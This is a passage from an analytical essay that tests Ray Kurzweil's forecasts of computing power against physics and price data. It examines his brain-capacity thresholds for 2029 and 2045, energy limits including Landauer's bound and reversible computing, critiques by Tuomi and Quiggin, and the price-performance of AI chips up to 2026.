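Press reports sometimes attribute a much smaller requirement to Kurzweil. The Hungarian news site Origo wrote in February 2026 that he had predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive when people could build technology capable of a trillion calculations per second. A trillion (10¹²) is 1/20,000 of the figure in his 2001 essay.

In a 2024 TED talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, Kurzweil recalled his old forecast: "I figured we'd need about a trillion calculations per second to do AGI." The broadcasting trade site NAB Amplify repeated the remark. He said nearly the same thing on the radio that June, according to the transcript in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024).

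Kurzweil cannot have meant a trillion for the whole brain, at least not in 1999. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he puts the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, as he does in his essay. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a 1999 article on his predictions, has "about 20 billion". Somebody probably dropped the word "million", which would mean that he was already using 2 × 10¹⁶ when he made the forecast.

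Kurzweil probably also left out "per constant dollar" when he gave the trillion figure. In both the talk and the radio interview, he had just been describing a chart whose unit is calculations per second per constant dollar. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, which he wrote, says that computers have reached half a trillion calculations per second per constant dollar. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* quotes him as saying that today's computers can do half a trillion calculations per second, with no mention of a dollar. A single Nvidia AI chip of 2024 could do thousands of times that, so the figure only makes sense per dollar.

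If the trillion is also a price, a trillion cps per dollar, then $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ cps. That is within the range of functional estimates that Kurzweil quoted in 2005 and equals Carlsmith's central figure. The date roughly fits too, because Kurzweil's fitted curve reaches that price in about 2020, and in 2005 he allowed about another decade for the software. This reading is an inference, since he never says "per dollar" when he mentions the trillion, but it removes a contradiction of four orders of magnitude that the literal reading leaves.

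### How he gets to 2045

The calculation for 2045 multiplies the computation that $1,000 buys by the world's yearly spending on it, which Kurzweil puts at $10¹², or 10⁹ lots of $1,000:

Early 2030s: 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ cps = 10²⁶ cps

Mid-2040s: 10⁹ × 10²⁶ cps = 10³⁵ cps

Kurzweil takes the world's population as ten billion, so all human brains together have 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ cps. By this estimate, the computers produced in a year would match that total in the early 2030s and have a billion times as much capacity in the mid-2040s.

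The calculation requires price-performance to rise a billionfold between 2031 and 2045, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps per $1,000. That is about 30 doublings in 14 years, so each would have to take less than six months. If price-performance doubled every year, as Kurzweil usually assumes, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps in about 2061.

His other figures do not support such a pace either. His own rule about errors in the brain estimate equates a factor of a billion with about 21 years, not 14. His fitted curve reaches 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 in 2049, and in 2045 it is still about 40 times too low. He also does not always start from 10¹⁷. In the questions and answers, Kurzweil says that $1,000 of computation in 2030 will be about a thousand times more powerful than a human brain, or 10¹⁹ cps. Getting from there to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 23 doublings, or one every eight months, which is much closer to his curve.

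So he probably never expected computing to double every six months. He seems to have combined a cautious figure for the early 2030s with a generous one for the mid-2040s. The four-year gap between his date and the one the curve gives would hardly matter in a forecast made forty years ahead, except that 2045 has become the best-known number in his work.

A more serious problem, which AI Impacts raises, is that the threshold of a billion is arbitrary. If machines equal to all of humanity appear in the early 2030s, it is unclear why a profound disruption should wait until they are a billion times more powerful. Kurzweil's reason is that machines merely equal to humanity would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly, but this does not explain why he chose a billion over a thousand or a million, which would already be enormous. At the pace his calculation implies, machines would reach a thousand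 times humanity's capacity in about 2036 and a million times in about 2040, and he could have defended either date with the same argument. AI Impacts allows that the billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should certainly have happened.

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers produced in one year with all the brains in existence, when he should compare all existing computers with all existing brains. The difference is minor, because when production doubles every year, total production to date is about twice the latest year's output, and faster growth makes the difference smaller. AI Impacts adds that the advantages Kurzweil lists for machines over brains, such as accurate memory and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time, do not show that machines are better overall.

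That last advantage has a cost, though. A machine that always runs at peak capacity always draws peak power.

### The least energy a calculation can use

Most logic gates destroy information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and nobody can tell afterwards which it was. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this loss has a physical price. The laws of thermodynamics do not allow the information simply to vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as disorder, and that means heat. Erasing one bit releases at least

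E = k_B·T·ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a quantity known as the Landauer limit. Cooling the computer lowers the limit, but a refrigerator has to use at least as much energy as the cooling saves in order to pump the heat back out into a warm room.

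Real chips are far from this limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a study of the ordinary silicon technology in computer chips, puts one 16-bit floating-point operation at about 150 femtojoules, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 50 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because an operation erases many bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that a processor may discard as much as one bit per gate in every clock cycle, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has roughly a thousand gates. The rest of the gap exists because chips use far more energy to represent a bit than physics requires.

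Moving data takes even more energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives about 600 femtojoules for sending one bit across a chip and about 5,000 for reading one from main memory. Reading a byte from main memory therefore takes as much energy as about 270 arithmetic operations. An artificial brain that had to read a new byte from main memory for every operation would use nearly all its energy on those reads.

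According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, the number of computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. By the paper's estimate, this trend would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years, between about 2031 and 2076. The range is wide mainly because the date depends on how many bits one assumes a computation erases.

Silicon should stop improving earlier. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* adds up the minimum losses from switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current, and arrives at a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, roughly 200 times better than the processors of 2023. At the old pace of one doubling every 1.57 years, chips would improve 200-fold in twelve years and reach the ceiling in about 2035. The estimate has wide error bars, and a cleverer design might beat it, but would have to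 do so by a very large factor to meet Kurzweil's threshold for 2045.

### The power each threshold would need

Kurzweil does not work out how much power his two thresholds would take, but his figures make it easy to calculate. The table below does so, treating one calculation as one arithmetic operation. For an AI chip of 2026, it assumes half a picojoule (5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) per 16-bit operation, which is about what the rated speed and power of Nvidia's Blackwell chips imply. The middle column uses the estimated ceiling for silicon. That ceiling is for 4-bit operations, which use less energy than 16-bit ones, so the column makes silicon look better than a like-for-like comparison would. The last column assumes a perfect machine that erases just one bit per operation.

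| Computing power | AI chip of 2026 | Ceiling for silicon | One erased bit per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain (10¹⁶ cps) | 5 kW | 2 W | 0.00003 W |
| All brains (10²⁶ cps) | 50 TW | 21 GW | 290 kW |
| A billion times all brains (10³⁵ cps) | 50 billion TW | 21 million TW | 290 TW |

A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. Humanity's total energy use, including fuel for transport and heating, averages about 20 TW.

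Power consumption does not make a new kind of computer necessary for human-level AI by 2029. Existing chips could match Kurzweil's estimate of one brain's computing capacity on 5 kW, about as much as two electric kettles use. That is about 250 times what a real brain uses, but any office building can supply it. Even his figure for detailed emulation, 10¹⁹ cps, would need 5 megawatts, which is modest for a data centre.

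Matching the computing capacity of all human brains is harder, and would take two and a half times the world's energy use with 2026 chips. At silicon's efficiency limit it would take 21 GW, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors, so ordinary chips could eventually do it. But Kurzweil expects the world to produce this much computing capacity every year from the early 2030s. If efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 2026 to 2032, one year's production would still draw about 3.5 TW, roughly the world's electricity supply.

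The threshold for 2045 is out of reach for silicon. At the estimated efficiency ceiling, 10³⁵ cps would need 21 million TW, more than 100 times all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Even if one brain needed only 10¹³ cps, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the power required would be 21,000 TW, still a thousand times what humanity uses.

Even if every computer were the perfect machine in the last column, running a single year's production would take 290 TW, more than fourteen times the world's present energy use. With a thousand erased bits per operation, which is more realistic for conventional circuits, it would take 290,000 TW, again more than all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

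The calculation would fail even sooner because of the price of electricity. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps in the mid-2040s, and the perfect machine would draw 290 kW at that speed. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running it would cost $29 an hour, so the electricity would cost more than the computer within a day and a half. Running all the computing hardware the world bought that year would cost about $250 trillion annually, 250 times its purchase price. Kurzweil's measure of price-performance includes only the purchase price. That was reasonable when buying a computer cost much more than running it, but it would be misleading by the 2040s.

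When the host of Science Friday asked whether AI would exhaust the world's energy, Kurzweil replied that solar and wind output was doubling every four years and would cover all needs in about ten years. He added that the Earth receives 10,000 times more sunlight than humanity requires. If he is right, and solar and wind supply 20 TW in 2034 and keep doubling every four years, they would supply about 135 TW in 2045. That is less than half of what the perfect machine needs, even if nothing else used any of it. Enough sunlight reaches the Earth to run the machine, but on his own figures people would not be collecting enough of it by 2045.

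Computing could still expand enormously. If silicon reached its ceiling and humanity used all its present energy for computers, they would have about a thousand times the capacity of all human brains. With a tenth of that energy, they would have about a hundred times the capacity. Nothing in Kurzweil's argument requires the multiple to be exactly a billion, so someone could lower the threshold to a hundred or a thousand and keep the rest of the argument. The Singularity would then be compatible with conventional chips, but it would differ from the event he describes, which involves a billionfold multiple.

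### Computing without erasing

Kurzweil knew heat was a problem when he wrote the 2005 book. He proposed, in part, using many slow processors instead of a few fast ones, since slower circuits can run at a lower voltage and use less energy for each operation. Chip makers did this, but he accepted that it would eventually not be enough, and he relied on reversible computing for the longer term.

Landauer's argument applies only to operations that lose information, and some gates lose none. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original three bits, so it loses no information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like this can carry out any computation.

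A long computation leaves behind many intermediate results, and deleting them would release the heat that reversible computing is meant to avoid. A reversible computer instead copies its answer and then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns all the other bits to their starting values. Only the copy takes up new memory, and erasing it later uses very little energy compared with the calculation that produced it.

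Reversible logic alone saves nothing if the circuits waste energy in other ways. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* explains that avoiding the Landauer limit also requires physically adiabatic circuits, which recover most of the energy of the electric charge they move. An ordinary chip stores a 1 as charge on a wire and clears it by letting the charge run to ground, which turns its energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns the charge to the power supply. It loses less energy the more slowly it does this, and in the ideal case, halving the speed halves the loss per operation.

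Reversible computing conflicts with Kurzweil's price curve, a problem he does not discuss. A machine running at a tenth of the speed needs ten times as many circuits to deliver the same cps, plus extra memory for intermediate results and extra time to run backwards. Reversible computing saves energy by using more hardware, but his forecast depends on getting more computation out of each dollar of hardware. It would suit a world where circuits cost almost nothing and electricity is the main expense. The 2045 calculation describes such a world only because it assumes that circuits will become that cheap first.

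Today's transistors are also poorly suited to running slowly, because they leak current even when idle. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the leakage at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor every 100 picoseconds, or one clock cycle at ten gigahertz. That is already about 350 times the Landauer limit, and a slower clock gives the transistor more time to leak in each cycle. Engineers can save some energy by building reversible circuits from ordinary silicon. To get below the Landauer limit, they would need switches that leak far less, and those would probably require a new substrate.

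Kurzweil concedes that reversible computing can save only so much energy, because heat and quantum effects cause occasional errors, and correcting an error erases information. He writes that if one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong, reversible computing would cut energy use by a factor of 10¹⁰ at most. That would reduce the perfect machine's power from 290 TW to 29 kW, enough for a handful of homes. The power needed for the 2045 threshold therefore ranges from what a few homes use to many times the sunlight falling on the Earth, depending almost entirely on technology that does not yet exist.

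He is confident that such technology will come, partly because the known physical limits on computing are so high. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, although it would have to become as hot as a thermonuclear explosion. Kurzweil estimates that a kilogram computing reversibly could stay cool and perform 10⁴² cps. He also describes a mechanical computer designed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, which would use tiny sliding rods to perform 10²¹ cps in a cubic centimetre. At that density, a machine performing 10³⁵ cps would fill a tenth of a cubic kilometre. These figures are good evidence that his threshold is physically possible, but very little evidence that it can be reached by 2045, because nobody has built Drexler's machine or anything like it.

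Reversible computing was still experimental in 2026. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that researchers had demonstrated reversible logic and measured the expected energy savings, but two decades later the chips in AI data centres still erase bits all the time. Vaire Computing, a start-up with staff in Britain and the United States, is trying to make adiabatic silicon chips commercially and has produced a test chip meant to recover part of the energy its circuits use. A product that cut a data centre's electricity bill by half or even nine tenths would be very valuable, but Kurzweil's threshold requires much more. Energy per operation would have to fall by a factor of 2.5 billion from the level of 2026 AI chips for the computers produced in 2045 to run on all the energy humanity uses now.

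## Whether the price of computing has followed the curve

Power limits Kurzweil's 2045 machines only if someone can afford to build them. On the curve he fitted in 2001, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, 10¹⁷ in 2026 and 10²⁶ in 2049. Critics challenged the trend behind the curve almost immediately, and we can now test it against 25 years of prices.

### Tuomi's objections

The most detailed early criticism was *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) by Ilkka Tuomi, a former Nokia scientist. He argued that Moore's law had never been true in any of its usual versions, and that people had preserved it by changing what it meant.

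Moore's 1965 article was about the chips that cost least to make per component. The number of components on them was doubling every year, and he expected it to reach about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, but by then he was counting components on the most complex chips available instead. By 1979 he was calling his line a limit, and most of the chips he plotted fell far below it. Other people supplied the famous doubling time of 18 months ("I never said 18 months", Moore complained). They applied it to the power of a processor, then to the power of a whole computer, and finally to the price of computing. None of these claims follows from the one before. For example, a faster processor speeds up a computer only as far as its memory and disks can keep up.

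Tuomi also objected to the way people draw the charts. A chip stays on sale for about ten years, and whoever plots it has to choose a year. Memory chips holding 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but dating them by the number shipped would put them at about 1983. Being able to move points by seven years is enough to make most data look like a straight line.

When Tuomi plotted all of Intel's processors, he found that the number of transistors had doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, then every 54. The count jumped again in the late 1990s because Intel began putting memory on the same chip as the processor. This took the Celeron from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months in 1998.

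These points count against the popular versions of Moore's law more than against Kurzweil, who tracks the cost of a calculation rather than the number of transistors on a chip. Tuomi's price figures are a bigger problem for Kurzweil. Economists who study computer prices try to correct for quality by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, and working out how the price of an unchanged machine would have moved. In the studies Tuomi collected, quality-adjusted prices for mainframes and their processors mostly fell 14 to 22 percent a year between the 1950s and the 1980s. Those for personal computers fell 28 to 30 percent a year in the 1980s. He concluded that the price of computing had halved every 32 to 45 months rather than every 18.

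Tuomi's percentages are sound, but he converted them to halving times incorrectly. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent halves in 23. His figures of 45 and 32 months are how long a price rising at those rates would take to double. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) gives the correct conversion: doubling every three years means a fall of 21 percent a year, and doubling every two years means a fall of 29 percent.

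The mistake matters most for the late 1990s. One study found that desktop computers, adjusted for quality, became 41 percent cheaper each year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi says this means prices halved every 24 months, but they actually halved every 16 months, faster than the 18-month rule he was disputing. Another method gave a fall of only 17 percent a year over nearly the same period, so the evidence for those years is weak both for and against the rule. For the earlier decades, his conclusion still holds after the correction. The economist Arnold Kling, summarising Tuomi's work, thought the true doubling time was perhaps closer to three years, and noted how much the difference matters for long-range forecasts like Kurzweil's.

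Tuomi attributed the growth to very unusual demand for chips. Whenever one market filled up, another appeared, from calculators and digital clocks to minicomputers, the IBM PC and the internet. In 1984 and 1985 no new market came in time. Customers bought about a third of what they had forecast, prices collapsed, and Intel shut about a dozen factories. Tuomi expected this run of new markets to end as computing grew to more than a couple of percent of national economies, because exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter". Smartphones and AI have since extended the run well beyond what he expected.

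### Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi published a second paper in 2003, challenging Kurzweil's claim that change is accelerating, and Kurzweil replied the same year. He wrote that the average price of a transistor had halved every 1.6 years and that, because transistors had also become faster, the price of a given amount of computation had halved about once a year.

In *Understanding Moores Law*, Moore calculates the price of a transistor by dividing the industry's yearly revenue by the number of transistors it makes. He gets about a hundred nano-dollars, or ten million transistors for a dollar. Kurzweil's transistor price halves every 1.6 years, which is a fall of 35 percent a year. Tuomi cites the same rate for the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors from 1985 to 1996, so he and Kurzweil agreed fairly well about how quickly processors were getting cheaper. But only Tuomi's figure includes improvements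 in speed, at least as buyers valued them.

Kurzweil also cited his own experience, in a passage that MIRI quotes. In 1967 he had used a computer at MIT that ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. He had recently paid $2,000 for one that ran a billion. If the first machine cost $3 million, the gain is about six-million-fold, or more than thirty-million-fold after inflation. The larger figure is 25 doublings in the 36 years to about 2003, the same number that his fitted curve gives.

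The remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Kurzweil counts calculations per dollar, so by his measure a machine that does twice as many for the same price is twice as good. A quality-adjusted price reflects what people will pay for the extra speed, and they may pay much less than double for a machine that is twice as fast. Whole computers also include keyboards, screens and disks, which improve more slowly than processors. Kurzweil's measure is the right one for testing his thresholds because he states them in calculations per second.

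Tuomi's measure is better for judging how useful the calculations are to people. Kurzweil partly conceded this in his reply, accepting that exponential growth in capability often brings only linear gains in usefulness. This is awkward for his forecast that exponentially cheaper computing will transform human life within a few decades, because linear gains in usefulness would do so much more slowly.

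On either man's figures the price falls exponentially. Even at 21 percent a year, computing becomes ten times cheaper in about ten years. But the forecast date depends on the rate. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ cps per $1,000, roughly from one brain to all human brains on Kurzweil's estimates, takes 33 doublings. That is 33 years at one doubling a year, 53 years at one every 1.6 years, the rate he gave for transistor prices, and 98 years if the price falls 21 percent a year. Counting from 2023, computing would reach 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 in 2056, 2076 or 2121, depending on which historical series is used.

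### How much computing people would buy

Quiggin accepted that computing would keep getting cheaper and asked how that would affect the economy. He first made the argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber signed John Q (2005). A doubling every two years would make computers a thousand times better in twenty years. People might then use them for much the same things as before, at almost no cost. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, as it had already taken over photography and music, and each industry it took over would begin to improve at the pace of computing.

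When the price of computing falls, the change in how much people buy and spend depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is constant at ε, the quantity bought is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price, and total spending is proportional to P^(1−ε). If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 41 percent more computing and spend 29 percent less on it. If the elasticity is 2, they buy four times as much and spend twice as much.

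If the elasticity stays below one, computing becomes an ever smaller part of the economy however cheap it gets, and growth elsewhere continues as usual. If it stays above one, computing's share keeps rising and raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Only a value very close to one gives the steady growth of about 3 percent that rich countries were used to, a balance economists call a knife-edge. As an example of the faster growth above that value, Quiggin cites communications, where the rate of technical progress went from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990.

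Kurzweil's model includes none of this, because it assumes that spending on computers grows at a fixed rate whatever they cost. The argument still gives him some support. In his *Singularity draft review*, Quiggin was unconvinced that the Singularity was near but would not rule out an unprecedented burst of growth. He thought the elasticity of demand was a bit greater than one, "but not a lot". Moore (2003), in *No exponential is forever*, put it higher, and credited the chip industry's growth to a unique technology and "an extremely elastic market".

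Quiggin also gave a reason why the elasticity might settle near one. In weather forecasting, each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last. If most problems eventually become like that, buyers will need exponentially more computing for steady progress, and falling prices will just about offset the added expense. Kurzweil conceded this same pattern to Tuomi.

Quiggin republished the review because he thought it had anticipated a current debate about AI and economic growth. Recent evidence from AI suggests that demand for computing is elastic. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computation a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 50% a year since 2023. Most of the increase must therefore come from buying more chips and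 running them for longer. If falling prices were the only cause, the elasticity would be about four. But AI companies are also buying more because they expect larger models to be worth more, which would raise demand even if prices didn't change.

### What stopped in 2005

Kurzweil's yearly doubling of 2001 relied on transistors becoming faster as well as more numerous. The growth in speed ended within four years.

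It had depended on Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the amount of charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same factor, the capacitance also falls to 0.7, V² falls to about half, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Together, these changes halve the power. The transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each 40 percent faster, without getting any hotter.

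The problem was the voltage a transistor needs to turn on. Each time designers lower it by 60 to 100 millivolts, about ten times as much current leaks through the transistor when it should be off. By about 2005 leakage had become so large that chip voltages stopped falling, at near one volt. From then on, each round of shrinking multiplied the heat per square millimetre by about 1.4, even if the chip ran no faster.

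Clock speeds stalled almost immediately. One reader of Quiggin's first post pointed out that Intel's fastest processor, at 3.8 gigahertz, was only 26 percent faster than its best of two years earlier. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s reach about 6 gigahertz, so clock speeds have not doubled in two decades. Kurzweil's 2005 book charted clock speeds up to 2016 using a 2002 industry forecast, and as MIRI notes, actual speeds fell far short of that forecast.

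Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only with work that a program can divide among them. Graphics processors took this furthest, and the calculations in neural networks divide very well. In the mid-2010s, MIRI still found steady exponential growth in computations per dollar, though it warned that heat might force chips to keep part of their circuitry switched off at any moment.

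Memory did worse. MIRI reports that the capacity of main memory chips had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but doubled only every two years after 1998 and only once between 2006 and 2010. The faster memory next to the processor had improved more slowly since 1990. Disk prices rose after floods closed factories in Thailand in 2011. This is a problem for Kurzweil, whose count of calculations leaves out the movement of data.

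The number of transistors on a chip, however, kept growing for longer than Kurzweil expected, but more slowly. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge in 2001, he wrote that the limits of flat chips were ten to fifteen years away, and the latest date he gave for the end of Moore's law was 2019. By then Moore's law had slowed but not ended, and nothing had replaced the flat chip. Nvidia's P100, an AI chip from 2016, has 15 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell chip from 2024 has 208 billion, or 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. Per piece of silicon, the number doubled about every three years.

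### AI chips since 2016

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips people actually buy has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 21 months, with an interval of 16 to 27 months. Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 with the P100 from nine years earlier. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher, which also works out to a doubling every 21 months.

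The answer depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits, or in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but the circuit that multiplies it is much smaller, so a chip can hold more of these circuits. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, and Nvidia has added units to its chips that multiply large blocks of them at once. Epoch AI accounts for differences in precision by weighting each operation by the number of bits it handles.

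Without the weighting, the answer depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a GB300 is about 7.5 times as fast as a P100, but a dollar buys only 1.4 times as much computing after nine years. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gain per dollar is about 21-fold, a doubling every two years. If the GB300 uses 4-bit numbers and the P100 uses 16-bit ones, the lowest precision the P100 can handle quickly, the gain is about 130-fold, a doubling every 15 months. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance to make chips of different ages comparable, but cautions that newer chips are often faster at lower precision.

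Kurzweil does not say how many bits a calculation uses, so his thresholds do not settle which precision to use. As of 2026, many companies run their models on 4-bit numbers with little loss of quality, so 4 bits is a fair choice for an artificial brain that has finished learning. Training usually takes 8 or 16. In either case, the gain from lowering precision is nearly used up, because engineers can halve 4 bits only twice more. A forecast that extends the past decade's growth to 2045 therefore includes a gain that cannot be repeated on the same scale.

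The updated chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book shows faster growth than Epoch AI's trend. It runs from 1939 to 2023 and includes only the machines with the best price-performance. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which means it doubled every 16 months. But on his 2001 curve, the gain over those 18 years should have been more than 200,000-fold, about twenty times what his own data show.

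### The score of the 2001 forecast

The table shows how many operations per second $1,000 buys on several chips, based on the highest speed each maker advertises for ordinary (dense) calculations. Real programs often reach less than half that speed. The RTX 4090 and 5090 are Nvidia's consumer graphics cards, priced at launch. Nvidia does not publish prices for its data-centre chips, the H100 and B200, so the table uses round figures within the range that buyers have reported. The figure for Google's TPU v6e comes from Epoch AI's estimate of performance per dollar.

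| Chip, year and price | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (2022), $1,599 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| H100 (2022), about $30,000 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 6.6 × 10¹³ | no 4-bit mode |
| B200 (2024), about $40,000 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| TPU v6e (2024), Epoch AI's estimate | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | no estimate |
| RTX 5090 (2025), $1,999 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ |

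The curve's value for 2023 is 1.1 × 10¹⁶. The RTX 4090, about the best value on sale that year, falls short of it by a factor of 52 at 16 bits and 13 at 4 bits. For 2026 the curve gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷, and the RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of 520 at 16 bits and 130 at 4 bits. The gap grew tenfold because the curve rose tenfold in three years while consumer cards came to offer hardly any more computing for the money. The 5090 is about a quarter faster than the 4090 and costs about a quarter more. Data-centre chips offer even less for the money, partly because Nvidia keeps a large share of the price as profit. Selling them at cost might give customers three or four times as much for their money, but this would be a one-time gain.

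A buyer in 2026 therefore gets as much computing per dollar as the curve projected for late 2019 when using 4-bit numbers, or for late 2017 when using 16-bit numbers.

The gap narrows if one grants conventional arithmetic the factor of 100 that Kurzweil allowed for it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090 does about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000. Multiplied by 100, that is about half the curve's value for 2023, a very good result for a forecast made 22 years earlier. By 2026, the shortfall is about twentyfold even with this generous allowance. The allowance cannot fairly apply to the 4-bit figures as well, because they already measure cheap, low-precision neural-network arithmetic.

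His forecast that supercomputers would match one brain by 2010 held up much better than the one about $1,000. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2011, and the fastest machines reached his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2013, about three years late, using only conventional chips. This forecast was presumably more accurate because a supercomputer's builder can spend more when computing costs more than expected.

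Renting changes the result again. In 2025 an H100 cost about $2.50 an hour to rent, so $1,000 bought 400 hours. Using those hours all at once, on 400 chips, would provide 4 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second for one hour, well above the curve's value for 2026. Using one chip for 17 days would provide 10¹⁵, about a hundredth of the curve's value. Spread over a year, $1,000 would pay for less than a twentieth of a chip. Whether rental prices support the forecast therefore depends on the rental period. Kurzweil's historical points are for machines that people bought and kept, so the purchase price is the fairer comparison.

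A later Kurzweil forecast has so far been less accurate. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days, "and we'll do it again in the next 25 years". At that pace, a dollar would buy about 1.3 million times as much computation in 2026 as in 2009. Nvidia's GTX 285 of 2009 cost about $400 and did 0.7 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Without adjusting for inflation, the RTX 5090 does about 30 times as many 32-bit operations per dollar, or about 470 times as many operations if it uses 4-bit numbers.

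The price of using AI has nevertheless fallen much faster than these comparisons suggest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware is only one cause, along with competition and more efficient software. The decline therefore doesn't show that hardware has followed Kurzweil's curve, though it may support some of the conclusions he drew from it.

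The shortfall hardly affects Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Twelve RTX 5090s, which cost about $24,000 at launch, can together perform 2 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, the speed he estimated for one brain in 2001. He had expected that speed to cost $1,000, but the difference is too small to make an AI company abandon a project.

If price-performance keeps growing at 49 percent a year from the RTX 5090's 4-bit figure, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps in about 2090. The ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth rate give 2076 and 2109. To reach 10²⁶ cps by 2045, price-performance would have to double about every six months from 2026 on, more than three times as fast as it has been.

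## Three-dimensional and molecular circuits

The price of computing would return to Kurzweil's curve only if something improved much faster than AI chips have since 2016. Kurzweil expected the improvement to come from the sixth paradigm, his name for whatever follows the flat integrated circuit. He described it sometimes broadly and sometimes narrowly, and whether it has arrived depends on the description.

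### What Kurzweil said would come next

According to the transcript in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil told his audience that at least twenty paradigms were candidates to replace Moore's law and that one could not necessarily tell which would prevail. He thought building circuits in three dimensions was the obvious direction, because a chip has one layer of circuitry while the brain is three-dimensional. Carbon nanotubes were his "favorite" way of doing this.

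After that, he sometimes described the sixth paradigm only as three-dimensional. In the interview that Edge published in about 2001, he called it "massively parallel computing in three dimensions". Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, described a sequence that starts with three-dimensional circuits and leads to computing with molecules, and eventually with subatomic particles. At other times he included molecules in the definition. The 2005 book calls the sixth paradigm "three-dimensional molecular computing", and he used the same phrase in talks (Kurzweil, 2006, 2007).

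Kurzweil therefore used the broad and narrow descriptions during the same period, rather than switching from molecules to stacking as molecular computing fell behind. According to a remark attributed to him in 2016, the sixth paradigm was already under way. If he said so, he must have meant the broad version, because stacked memory chips were on sale that year and molecular computers were not. Yet in 2024, both on Science Friday and in an article for Next Big Idea Club, he listed the technologies behind his chart and ended with the integrated circuit. That suggests he still counted the AI chips at the end of the chart as part of the fifth paradigm.

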